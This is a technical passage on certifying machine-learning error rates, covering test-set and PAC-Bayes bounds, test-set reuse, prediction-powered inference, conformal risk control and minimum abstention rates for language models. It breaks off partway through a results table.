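Suppose a developer has 60 examples and wants 90% confidence. If she trains on 30 and the model makes one error on the other 30, the exact upper limit on its error rate is 12.4%. If she instead trains on all 60 and the model has the same error rate on them, even the best conceivable PAC-Bayes bound would match 12.4% only with a divergence of at most 0.8 nats, about the information in one yes-or-no choice. The usual version, with its extra ln(2√n), could not match it even with a divergence of zero. She would do better with PAC-Bayes only if the extra 30 training examples made the model much more accurate.

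Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, reached the opposite conclusion. Self-certified learning, as they define it, uses all the available data both to train a predictor and to give it a tight certificate. They compared the two approaches on four public data sets, discarding up to 98% of the examples to simulate scarce data. With 92 emails left in a spam data set and 75 molecules in a chemical one, the test-set limits on error were between 70% and 80%. The PAC-Bayes limits stayed below 20% for the emails and below 50% for the molecules.

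However, the test sets held only a tenth of the data. For the emails that was about nine examples, and at the study's confidence level even a perfect score on nine examples cannot bring the limit below 31%. The PAC-Bayes certificates used 20% to 50% of the data. A test set of 46 emails, half the total, could have brought the limit down to 7% if the network made no mistakes. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report similar results with 20% held out, but 18 emails still cannot give a limit below 17%. Their experiment seems to show mainly that a tenth of a tiny data set is too small for testing.

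### Priors learned from part of the data

Those certificates could use so much of the data because of how the study chose its priors. A prior may depend on data that the bound is not computed on. A developer can therefore train a network on half the examples, centre the prior on it, train the posterior on all the examples, and compute the certificate from the half not used for the prior. The divergence then measures only the change made in the last stage of training.

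*Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* used this method for its 1.55% certificate on handwritten digits. The prior came from half of the 60,000 training images. On separate test images, the network at the prior's centre and the randomised network after further training both had an error of 1.04%. The divergence was only a few nats. Training on the second half hardly changed the network, so those images served mostly to test it.

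When the divergence is close to zero, the certificate is nearly a Chernoff test-set limit plus a small extra term. The randomised network was wrong on about 1.3% of its training images. If the prior network had a similar error on the 30,000 images not used to train it, the exact binomial limit on its error would be about 1.4%. That limit would apply to an ordinary network with fixed weights, whereas the published certificate covers only the randomised one.

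Unlike a plain test, the method could use the second half of the data to improve the network and still certify the improved version, if the divergence stayed small. That did not happen on the digits. Foong and colleagues report that Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2021), who studied data-dependent priors in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, also said that a test set would give tighter bounds.

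Splitting the data once also wastes information, since the certificate ignores how the prior performed on anything but the last part. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tries to recover it by splitting the data into several parts and updating the prior after each one. It writes the error of the newest randomised network as a sum of two terms:

error of new network = (error of new network − γ × error of previous network) + γ × error of previous network,

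where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets varies little from example to example when the two networks make similar mistakes, so a modest sample can bound it tightly. The same decomposition then applies to the previous network, and so on back to the first. Each network's term uses all the data that played no part in choosing its own prior. The method gave tighter limits than earlier data-dependent priors on images of digits and clothing, but these are again limits for randomised networks.

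### Training on a few examples and testing on the rest

A sample-compression bound applies when someone could rebuild the trained model from a small subset of the training examples. The other examples then act as a test set, but the bound includes a penalty because the subset was chosen after seeing all the data. There are C(n, m) ways to choose m examples from n, so a union bound adds roughly ln C(n, m) to the penalty.

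If the bank's filter depended on only 100 of the 10,000 emails and made no mistakes on the other 9,900, the limit would be about 5.6%. If those 100 emails were picked at random before training, the term that accounts for choosing them would disappear and the limit would be 0.03%. But a filter trained on 100 random emails would almost certainly make mistakes on the other 9,900.

Pick-to-Learn, an algorithm by Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), chooses its training examples deliberately. It trains on a small set, finds the remaining example that the model handles worst, adds it to the set and trains again. It stops when the model handles all the remaining examples well enough. The final model depends only on the chosen examples and the order in which they were chosen, and the algorithm can reconstruct that order, so the bound applies to an ordinary network with fixed weights. The method requires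 repeated training, and a hard problem may need so many examples that accounting for their selection makes the bound much looser.

### Certifying through a simpler network

*Bound to Disagree* uses these methods to certify a network without compressing it, randomising it or training it on a chosen subset. It starts with a surrogate, a second network with a good error bound of its own, and adds to that bound a limit on how often the two networks disagree. It calculates this limit by applying the exact binomial formula to unlabelled examples.

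The experiments covered a small network for handwritten digits and ResNet18, a common image classifier, for CIFAR-10. All limits below hold with 99% confidence. The last row is an estimate of what an exact test would have given if the disagreement images, about 11,000 digits and 9,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, had also been labelled. It assumes that the target's error on those images would have matched its measured error.

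| Source of the surrogate's certificate | Limit on target, digits | Limit on target, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| PAC-Bayes with a learned prior | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Compression after partial training | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Pick-to-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Measured error of the target, for comparison | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Exact test of the target itself | 0.7% | 6.4% |

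The surrogate with a plain test-set bound gave the lowest limits on both problems. Two of the others also relied heavily on data held back from early training. The compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate, for example, first trained on half the training images, and the adapter that recorded its later changes took only about 30 bytes. This surrogate improved little, if at all, after the first stage.

The compressed surrogate was wrong on about 15% of CIFAR-10 images and the target on 6%, so the target was right on most of the images the surrogate got wrong. Adding the limit on the surrogate's error to the limit on disagreement between the two models counts each of those images twice. At these error rates, the sum cannot fall below about 24%, even with a perfect certificate for the surrogate.

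A more practical use is to certify a change to a model. Suppose the bank has tested its filter and then rounds the weights to make it run faster. It can use its many unlabelled emails to put an upper limit on how often the rounded filter disagrees with the original. *Bound to Disagree* did this for two language models that classify product reviews, and the best 4-bit versions had disagreement limits of about 2%. Adding the disagreement limit to the original model's error limit would give an error limit for the rounded model without any new labels.

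### Using one test set many times

An exact limit assumes that nothing learned from the test set influenced the model. In practice, developers test a model, look at the score, change something and test again. The union bound can still cover this if it counts every model the developers might have tested, including those they would have tried if earlier scores had been different.

Suppose the bank's developers submit up to 200 filters, one after another, to a colleague who keeps the 10,000 test emails. The developers may base each new filter on all the colleague's previous answers, so the number of possible filters depends on how much information those answers contain. The margins below use Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05.

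| What the colleague reveals | Filters that might have been submitted | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 200 filters are in | 200 | 2.0 |
| Whether each filter beats the best so far, stopping at the fourth success | 66 million | 3.2 |
| Whether each filter beats the best so far, with no such stop | about 2^200 | 8.4 |
| The exact number of errors each time | about 10^796 | 30.3 |

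Repeated scoring on the same test set is a real danger, although the last margin is pessimistic. Without reading any emails, someone could submit 1,000 lists of random guesses, receive an exact score for each, reverse every list that scored below 50%, and take a majority vote of all the lists. The vote would be right on about 60% of the test emails but only 50% of new ones.

Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* and propose a defence for competitions with public rankings. Their algorithm publishes a rounded score only if the new score beats the previous best by a set amount, so competitors learn almost nothing from most submissions. The possible error in the best published score grows very slowly with the number of submissions. However, it shrinks with the cube root of the test set's size instead of the square root, so it can be large when the test set is small.

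Ordinary reuse of a test set seems to do much less harm than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been tuning models on the old test sets for years. Accuracy fell by 3–15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11–14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. If the newer models had owed their lead to overfitting, the lead should have shrunk on the new images, but it grew slightly. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the images had been selected.

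Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred Kaggle contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Entrants could check their scores on one test set throughout a contest, while a second, used only once, decided the result. Comparing the two sets of scores showed little sign of substantial overfitting. This may be partly because competing models make many of the same mistakes, as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found for ImageNet, so they offer fewer separate chances of a lucky score than the union bound allows for. The evidence comes from people trying to build good models, so it would be risky to extend it to an automated search that queries the same test set thousands of times.

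A training-based bound of the kind that Zhu and colleagues proved does not weaken with reuse, because it holds for every possible adapter at once. Developers can keep training new adapters on the same prompts, look at every score, and still have a valid limit on each adapter's error. This matters most when developers choose new models based on earlier scores and the models have very short descriptions. If the list of models is fixed in advance, a held-out set of 4,096 prompts could certify more than 10^19 models at once with the same 7.7-point penalty that the mathematics adapter's bound included for new prompts.

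### Stretching a few human labels

Sometimes human labels are scarce but a second model can label as many examples as anyone wants. Treating the machine labels as correct gives a narrow margin around a possibly wrong figure. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, uses the human labels to correct the machine's average:

estimated error = error rate according to the machine + average of (human verdict − machine verdict).

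Each verdict is 1 if the filter was wrong and 0 if it was right. The first term comes from a large sample with machine labels only, and the correction comes from a small sample with both kinds of label. Bias in the machine labels does not bias the estimate, because the correction removes it on average.

Suppose the bank has staff verdicts on 1,000 emails and machine verdicts on another 100,000, and the filter's error is 4%. An estimate from the staff verdicts alone is typically off by 0.62 percentage points. If the machine disagrees with the staff on 1% of emails, equally often in each direction, the combined estimate is typically off by only 0.32 points, as if the bank had nearly four times as many staff verdicts. If they disagree on 4% of emails, the combined estimate is no better than the one from staff verdicts alone. A later version of the method gives the machine verdicts less weight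 when they are unreliable, so they add little error to the estimate.

In language model evaluation, the savings have been modest. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding GPT-4's verdicts was as useful as having up to 50% more human labels. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of correction can save more than half of the human labels. This seriously restricts developers of the most capable models, who may have no better model to use as the judge.

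The usual intervals for prediction-powered inference also rely on a large-sample normal approximation, so they are not guaranteed in the way an exact binomial limit is. The approximation is weakest when corrections are rare, and in the bank's example only about 10 of the 1,000 staff verdicts differ from the machine's. Hoeffding's inequality would give a proven limit, but each correction can be anything from −1 to 1, which doubles the margin from 3.9 points to 7.7 and removes the gain. An inequality that accounts for the corrections' variance can recover part of that gain. If the release decision needs a proven limit, the bank should also compute the exact limit from the 1,000 human verdicts. To use the lower of the two limits, it should give each half of δ.

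## How does post-processing turn a calibration set into a guaranteed error rate?

If a test shows that the bank's filter makes too many mistakes, the bank can let it decide only the emails on which its confidence is high and send the rest to staff, instead of training another filter. This kind of post-processing changes how the bank uses the network's outputs but leaves the network itself fixed. The bank picks a target error rate α, then uses a calibration set (labelled emails that played no part in training) to find a confidence threshold that meets the target. Because the network was finished before anyone drew the calibration set, the bound has to account only for the choice of threshold.

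### Certifying one threshold

Suppose the bank wants at most 5% errors (α = 0.05) among the emails the filter decides, and accepts a 10% chance (δ = 0.1) that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee false. Staff label 1,000 fresh emails. Before looking at any results, the bank picks a confidence threshold of 0.95. At that threshold the filter decides 600 of the emails and gets 15 wrong, an error rate of 2.5%.

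Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 4.4 points, giving an upper limit of 6.9%, so the threshold fails. The exact binomial limit for 15 errors in 600 is about 3.5%, so the threshold passes. To pass with Hoeffding's inequality, the bank would have needed about 1,840 decided emails at the same error rate.

The binomial formula applies to the decided emails even though their number depends on the sample. Whatever that number is, the decided emails are independent draws from all emails that clear the threshold.

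At this threshold, the model abstains on 40% of emails, which staff then have to read. A lower threshold would save them work, but the bank would have to reuse the same 1,000 emails to try one.

### Moving to the next threshold

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) turns the search for a better setting into a series of statistical tests. Each test assumes that the setting's true error is above α. The p-value is the probability of seeing this few errors or fewer if the true error were exactly α. A setting passes if its p-value is at most δ. When answers are simply right or wrong, this is the same as requiring the exact limit on the setting's error to be no higher than α.

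With M settings, the union bound would require each p-value to be at most δ/M. Fixed-sequence testing lets the bank compare each p-value with δ instead. The bank lists its thresholds in advance, from most to least cautious, tests them in that order, and stops at the first failure.

| Confidence threshold | Emails decided | Errors | Error rate | Exact limit | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
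| 0.95 | 600 | 15 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.002 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 700 | 24 | 3.4% | 4.5% | 0.03 | Pass |
| 0.85 | 780 | 34 | 4.4% | 5.5% | 0.23 | Fail |

The bank can use the threshold of 0.90, which lowers the abstention rate to 30%. It must stop at 0.85 even if a later threshold on the list would have passed. If it had split δ equally among 20 thresholds instead, each p-value would have needed to be below 0.005, and only the first threshold would have qualified.

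The bank can certify a threshold whose true error is above 5% only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Later tests cannot raise that probability, so the bank does not have to divide δ among the thresholds.

The argument needs an order that doesn't depend on the calibration data. Suppose 20 settings all have a true error just above 5% and make unrelated mistakes, so that each has about a 10% chance of passing. In a fixed order, the bank certifies a bad setting only if the first one passes. If it looks at the results and starts with whichever setting did best, it goes wrong whenever any of the 20 passes, which happens 88% of the time. (Neighbouring thresholds share most of their emails, so for them the figure would be lower.)

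The certificate is for 5%, the target the bank set beforehand. The bank can't quote the table's 4.5% with the same confidence, because it used the data to choose that row.

*Learn then Test* also covers post-processing with several adjustable numbers, where no order for testing the settings is obviously right. The developer can use part of the data to learn a promising order and the rest to run the tests. Alternatively, the developer can start from several points on the list, say 20, and give each start a twentieth of δ. If several settings pass, the developer may choose any of them, even by looking at the calibration data again, because the guarantee covers all of them at once.

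### Binary search and the price of abstaining

An earlier method, from Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), searches for the threshold more quickly. It sorts the calibration examples by confidence, starts with a threshold near the middle of the list, and calculates the exact binomial limit on the error among the examples above it. If the limit is below the target, it tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one, halving the range each time. This takes about log₂ m steps for m examples, and each step gets an equal share of δ. Geifman and El-Yaniv state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error among the answered cases is no higher than the target.

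They tested it on ImageNet with ResNet-50, using about 25,000 images for calibration and another 25,000 for testing. They counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five. With a target error rate of 2% and δ = 0.001, the network answered 59% of the test images and was wrong on 1.9% of those.

The measured error is good, but the exact formula doesn't give the published limit of 2.0%. At the chosen threshold, the network answered about 14,850 calibration images and got 1.81% of them wrong. For δ = 0.001, those numbers give a limit of 2.2% for a single threshold, and 2.3% when δ is split across 15 steps. A limit of 2.0% would hold with about 95% confidence instead of 99.9%. The CIFAR-10 results show a similar gap.

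The proof also treats each threshold as fixed in advance, but the search picks each one using earlier results from the same images. The guarantee still holds if the true error among answered images always rises as the threshold falls, because the first bad threshold to pass must then lie on one path that the sample doesn't influence. Without that assumption, a developer could divide δ among all 25,000 possible thresholds, which would raise the ImageNet limit only to about 2.5%.

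The experiments give a realistic picture of how much a network has to leave unanswered. The table shows abstention rates on the new images. (CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 with 100 categories.)

| Task | Abstention rate, 2% target | Abstention rate, 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15% | 4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79% | 56% |
| ImageNet, correct label in the top five | 41% | 12% |
| ImageNet, correct label first | 74% | 51% |

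In all eight cases the measured error was below the target. How often the network must abstain depends on how accurate it is and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For another network on ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two measures of confidence, setting the threshold so that the network answered 60% of the images. The error was 10% when they measured confidence by the network's highest output score, and more than 20% when they measured it by how much the output varied as random units were switched off. The guarantee holds for either measure, but with the worse one the network has to abstain far more often to reach the same target.

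### Giving several answers

Instead of abstaining, a model can return a set of possible answers, with more of them when it is unsure. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used way to do this, split conformal prediction:

1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the input badly, such as one minus the probability the model gives to that answer.
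2. Calculate the score of the correct answer for each of the n calibration cases.
3. Sort these scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than that cut-off.

With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 5%, the cut-off is the 951st smallest score. The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. The score of the new case's correct answer is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 scores, so it exceeds the cut-off with probability at most 50/1,001, just under 5%. If no scores are tied, this probability is also at least α − 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases, so the error rate is not far below the 5% target.

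The guarantee holds however bad the score is. If the scores were random noise, each set would be a random selection of answers, large enough to include the right one 95% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that such sets would be useless.

With only two possible labels, as in the bank's case, a set that contains both is the same as abstaining. But the 5% now limits how often the correct label is missing across *all* emails, including those where the filter returned both labels and could not be wrong. If the filter returns both labels for 40% of emails and a single label for the rest, up to 8.3% of those single labels could be wrong without the overall rate exceeding 5%.

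### Losses that only fall with caution

Raising the threshold can increase or decrease the share of wrong decisions among *decided* emails, because it removes right decisions as well as wrong ones. It never increases wrong decisions as a share of all emails. A loss is monotone if a more cautious setting never increases it on any case. From here on, λ is the adjustable setting, and a larger λ is more cautious.

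*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows that a developer can search every setting without dividing δ among them if the loss is monotone. For each λ, the developer calculates an upper limit on the risk at confidence level 1 − δ, then chooses the smallest λ for which that limit, and the limit at every more cautious setting, is below α. If the calibration cases are independent draws from the deployment distribution, the true risk at the chosen setting is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

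The reasoning resembles that for fixed-sequence testing. Let λ* be the setting at which the true risk is exactly α. Every setting with a higher risk is less cautious than λ*, so the procedure can choose one of them only if the limit at λ* fell below the true risk there. Because λ* depends on the distribution, not the sample, this happens with probability at most δ. Bates and colleagues note that without monotonicity, the proof would need uniform convergence over all the settings.

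The method also works when some mistakes are more serious than others. In an example from Bates and colleagues, a system reads brain scans and returns a set of diagnoses, and leaving out a stroke counts 1,000 times as much as leaving out "normal". The exact binomial limit doesn't apply to such losses, so they recommend a limit that adapts to how much the loss varies. For losses of 0 or 1, they advise always using the exact limit. The network's training data can come from a different distribution, because only the calibration and deployment cases have to come from the same one.

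Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal prediction to any bounded monotone loss. If the loss can never exceed B, the procedure chooses the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the n calibration cases) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The left-hand side is the average loss over n + 1 cases if the new case had the worst possible loss. If we also knew the new case's actual loss, we could choose the smallest λ that keeps the average over all n + 1 cases at or below α. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at this λ is at most α. The real procedure uses the worst possible loss for the new case instead, so its λ is at least as large. Because the loss never increases with λ, the expected loss is still at most α.

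### Two promises that are easy to confuse

Suppose the bank uses both procedures to limit wrong decisions as a share of all emails, with 1,000 calibration emails and α = 5%. Conformal risk control allows the lowest threshold at which the filter makes at most 49 wrong decisions on those emails. Bates and colleagues' procedure, with the exact limit and δ = 0.1, allows at most 40.

The stricter rule controls the error rate for the calibration set the bank actually drew, except with probability δ. Conformal risk control limits the average error rate over new emails and all the calibration sets the bank might have drawn, so a threshold that is too high after one sample can offset one that is too low after a lucky sample.

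If no scores are tied, we can calculate how much the true miss rate of split conformal prediction varies between calibration sets. With a 5% target and 1,000 calibration cases, the miss rate averages 5.0%, but it is above 5% for nearly half of calibration sets and above 5.9% for one in ten. With 100 cases, one set in ten gives a miss rate above 7.8%, and with 10,000 cases, one in ten gives a rate above 5.3%.

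The experiments in *Conformal Risk Control* show similar variation. In one, a network marked growths in images of the gut, and the target was to miss at most 10% of each growth's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the average miss rate was 9.87%, which met the target. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so the miss rate must have exceeded 10% in many splits, though some of the variation comes from the limited number of test images.

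A bank that calibrates its filter once and then runs it on millions of emails needs the stricter guarantee, because all its results depend on that one calibration set. A guarantee that holds on average suits a company that recalibrates often, or one that runs hundreds of separately calibrated systems and cares about their combined error. People can describe either as "a 95% guarantee", so anyone relying on one needs to know what the 95% refers to.

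The table sets out the five procedures. Those with a 1 − δ promise assume independent draws, while the other two need only exchangeability.

| Procedure | What it limits | Further condition | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective classification by binary search | Errors among answered cases | Error rises as the threshold falls, for the proof to hold | With probability 1 − δ |
| Learn then Test | Any loss with a valid test | Order fixed beforehand, or δ divided | With probability 1 − δ |
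| Risk-controlling prediction sets | Any monotone loss with a valid upper limit | Some setting has zero loss | With probability 1 − δ |
| Split conformal prediction | How often the correct answer is missing | None | On average |
| Conformal risk control | Any bounded monotone loss | The most cautious setting meets the target | On average |

### When more caution can increase the loss

*Conformal Risk Control* proves that when the loss isn't monotone, the procedure's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to B, the worst possible value, whatever the target. With enough unrelated settings to choose from, some setting will have a low loss on the calibration set by luck, and the procedure may pick it. One repair is to replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The new loss is monotone, but if the original moves up and down a lot, the procedure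 becomes far too cautious.

The bank's first target, the error rate among decided emails, is one of these awkward cases. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, writes it as a loss of 1 for a wrong decision, 0 for a right one and α for an abstention. The average loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among decided cases is at most α. Raising the threshold makes the filter abstain on more emails. The loss falls from 1 to α on those it would have got wrong and rises from 0 to α on those it would have got right.

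Angelopoulos shows that the procedure's essential requirement is stability, meaning that the expected loss on a case rises little when the procedure chooses its setting without that case. If leaving the case out adds at most β to the expected loss, and the setting chosen with all n + 1 cases has an expected loss of at most α − β, then the deployed setting has an expected loss of at most α. For a monotone loss, β is zero, which recovers the original theorem.

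How much this helps depends on β. Angelopoulos proves a general limit on the excess for any loss between 0 and 1, provided that some setting has zero loss. With 1,000 calibration cases and 101 possible settings, this limit is about 7.5 percentage points, which is useless for a 5% target. Estimates for particular problems are much smaller. For a model that could abstain on ImageNet images, with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% accuracy target, β was estimated at 0.006. Accuracy was very slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above 90% with the target tightened by β. For a gut-image task in which the loss was the share of marked pixels that were healthy, β was estimated at about 0.00007.

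Learn then Test was more conservative in these experiments, as expected given its stronger guarantee. The corrected procedure controls only an average. Angelopoulos also estimated β by resampling the calibration data, and says that proving guarantees for this estimate remains future work. The corrected procedure therefore seems reliable in the cases tested, but the limit it gives, as he used it, isn't fully proven. Fixed-sequence testing is the safer choice for the bank's release decision.

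### Changing an existing policy as little as possible

Sometimes post-processing adjusts decisions that people already rely on, such as a clinical routine or a rule that a regulator has approved. In *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the new policy that agrees with the old one as often as possible while keeping the probability of a serious loss below a set limit.

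They prove that if the probabilities were fully known, the best policy would switch to a safer decision only where that would reduce the risk most. In practice, they train a model to estimate this reduction for each case. To make as few switches as possible, they then use calibration data to find the highest cut-off that keeps (serious losses + 1)/(n + 1) within the budget.

If the fallback can never cause a serious loss, lowering the cut-off cannot increase the risk, and the policy meets the budget on average, assuming only exchangeability. Otherwise, under further conditions, the expected risk may exceed the budget by an amount proportional to (log n)/n. This excess shrinks quickly as n grows, but a developer cannot calculate a number to certify because the constant of proportionality depends on the unknown distribution.

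Joshi and colleagues tried the method on chest X-rays, where a system had to choose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. They assigned each combination of action and true diagnosis a loss from 0 to 10 and counted 7 or more as serious. The loss from additional testing never exceeded 6, so it was a safe fallback. The existing policy caused a serious loss in 4% of cases. To meet a 2% limit on serious losses, the method sent 6% of cases for additional testing, which raised the average loss from 0.53 to 0.63. Sending everyone for additional testing would have raised it to 3.42.

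Their other main experiment had no safe fallback. A small language model (Qwen3-4B) answered multiple-choice questions unless the method passed them to a larger one (Qwen3-32B), which wrote out its reasoning before answering. The baseline passed questions to the larger model at random until the error rate met the same budget.

| Error budget | Passed on by the method | Passed on at random | Computation saved |
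|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 78% | 91% | 12% |
| 30% | 48% | 63% | 19% |
| 35% | 25% | 36% | 18% |

The measured error matched the budget in every row, but Joshi and colleagues don't claim to have verified the conditions of their theorem here. The larger model was itself wrong on 23.4% of questions, so the system could not have met a much lower budget. The saving in computation may also be smaller than the table shows, because choosing which questions to pass on requires internal activations from both models for every question, while the published formula counts only the computation of the model that answers.

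### Training with the calibration step in view

Post-processing can only use the confidence scores that training produced. A network trained for accuracy alone may not reliably give its mistakes lower confidence than its correct answers, and meeting the guarantee then requires many abstentions or false alarms. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) trained a classifier together with its rule for abstaining, and reported a consistently better trade-off between the error rate and the share of cases answered.

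*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) puts the calibration procedure inside the training loop. It splits each small batch of training examples in two. One half is a practice calibration set used to choose the threshold, and the other is used to measure performance at that threshold. When the network marks growths in gut images, the threshold is the network's score for one particular pixel, so training can calculate how a small change to the weights would move the threshold. Training then adjusts the weights to improve performance after calibration.

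None of this affects the guarantee, because the developer draws a fresh calibration set after training ends and applies conformal risk control to the finished network.

In the gut-image experiment, Yeh and colleagues set targets of missing 1%, 5% or 10% of each growth on average. Ordinary post-processing met the targets, but at the 1% target it marked as much as 80% of healthy pixels as growth. A doctor would learn almost nothing from such an image, despite the guaranteed miss rate. Training with the calibration step led to 23–42% fewer healthy pixels being marked as growth, on average across the three targets, and still controlled the miss rate.

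They also applied the method to a battery that buys and sells electricity, aiming to limit the average loss on the worst 10%, 5% or 1% of days instead of the average over all days. To do this, they extended conformal risk control to a family of risk measures that give more weight to large losses. A score combining profit, battery wear and spare capacity was 7.2–22.6% better than with post-processing alone. Training for the same score without the calibration step brought no improvement once the limit on worst-day losses applied.

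Ordinary post-processing already met the targets in both experiments, so training this way improved usefulness rather than error control. The guarantee still holds only on average, and it still requires exchangeable cases and, in most versions, a monotone loss. Training this way also takes more effort than choosing a threshold. It makes most sense when ordinary post-processing meets its target only by abstaining on most cases or flagging nearly everything.

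## When can language models meet such a guarantee, and when is it impossible?

A calibration procedure can meet any error target by declining every input, so a guarantee is of little use until we know what fraction of inputs the system still answers. For a language model, that fraction depends first on the base error μ, its error rate when it answers every input. If μ is well below the target α, the model may not have to decline any inputs. If μ is above α, the model must decline at least some minimum fraction of them, whatever the calibration method.

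### The minimum abstention rate

Suppose each output has a loss between 0 and 1, and the system answers a share p of its inputs. The base error is the sum of two parts. The answered inputs contribute at most αp, because the error among them must be at most α. The declined inputs contribute at most 1 − p, because no loss exceeds 1. So

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p),

which rearranges to

abstention rate = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

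*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) applies this formula to Qwen2.5-72B, a public model with 72 billion weights, on the task of finding names in news stories. The model's base error is 24%, so it must decline at least 15.6% of its inputs (0.14/0.90) to meet a 10% error target. The 3-billion-weight version has a base error of 42% and must decline at least 35.6%.

If every output is either right or wrong, a base error of 24% means 240 errors in 1,000 outputs. Declining to answer in 156 of those cases leaves 84 errors among 844 answers, just under 10%. Declining in 140 is not enough, because the remaining 100 errors are 11.6% of the 860 answers given.

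Improving the calibration set, the inequality or the confidence score cannot lower the minimum, because its derivation uses none of them. But a developer has to estimate μ. With 1,000 labelled cases and Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence, the developer can prove a minimum of only 11.3%, rather than 15.6%.

If no loss can exceed some M below 1, M replaces the 1 in the denominator and the minimum rises, because declining an input removes less error. With M = 0.6, the minimum is 28%. If α limits wrong answers as a share of all inputs rather than of answered inputs, the minimum is μ − α, or 14% here.

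*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the option to decline to Chow (1970), who derived the best rule for trading errors against refusals when the penalty for each is known. The rule declines an input when its probability of error is above a threshold. The paper credits El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) with the modern version, which trades the error among answered cases against the share of cases answered. Kotte acknowledges this work and calls the algebra of the minimum elementary, but recommends calculating the minimum before trying to calibrate anything.

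### What a poor score costs

A system reaches the minimum abstention rate only if it would have answered every declined input incorrectly. With real confidence scores, it also declines some inputs it would have answered correctly. If it would have been wrong on a share q of the declined inputs, it needs to abstain at a rate of (μ − α)/(q − α). The table uses μ = 24% and α = 10%.

| Declined inputs that would have been wrong | Abstention rate needed | Correct answers withheld, as a share of all inputs |
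|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.6% | 0% |
| 75% | 21.5% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 35% | 17.5% |
| 30% | 70% | 49% |
| 24% (the score has no information) | 100% | 76% |

In the last row, 24% of the remaining answers are wrong at any threshold, so the only valid choice is to decline everything.

Some scores are much better than others at separating right outputs from wrong ones. One measure is how often a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For names in news stories, Kotte found that this figure was 54%, barely better than chance, for a score based on the gap between the model's two most likely tokens. It was 71% for self-consistency, the share of ten sampled answers that match the model's main answer. On trivia questions, self-consistency reached 82%.

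*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) shows how much a better score can change the result, though the rates it reports are measured and carry no guarantee. With an average-likelihood score, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model could answer only 0.9% of science questions at a 10% error rate. When the researchers had the model check its own answers and used the result as the score, it could answer 46.3%. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, the same change helped much less, and a simpler score based on total likelihood did better.

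A method that reduces errors may also withhold many good answers, a loss that *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls "lost value". Averaged over eleven models, one of the paper's methods declined 12.3% of questions and reduced wrong answers, as a share of all questions, by 4.2 percentage points. If the method changed nothing else, the models would have answered about two-thirds of the declined questions correctly.

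### Kotte's 716 configurations

In a single-author preprint, Kotte tested when certification succeeds across eight data sets and six public models with 3 to 72 billion weights. Each configuration combines a model, a data set, a confidence score and a target of 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. Six scores were available, though not for every model and task. Kotte calibrated on 60% of each data set and tested on the rest, using fixed-sequence testing with δ = 0.1.

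Kotte compared Hoeffding's inequality, the empirical Bernstein bound and a bound based on betting. The empirical Bernstein bound gives a smaller margin than Hoeffding's when losses vary little. In the betting bound, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, case by case, that the true error is below α. If the error is α or more, the bets lose money or break even on average, so the chance that the gambler ever multiplies the stake by 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.1, the threshold passes if the stake has grown tenfold.

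| Task | Average base error | Configurations | Certified, Hoeffding | Certified, Bernstein | Certified, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
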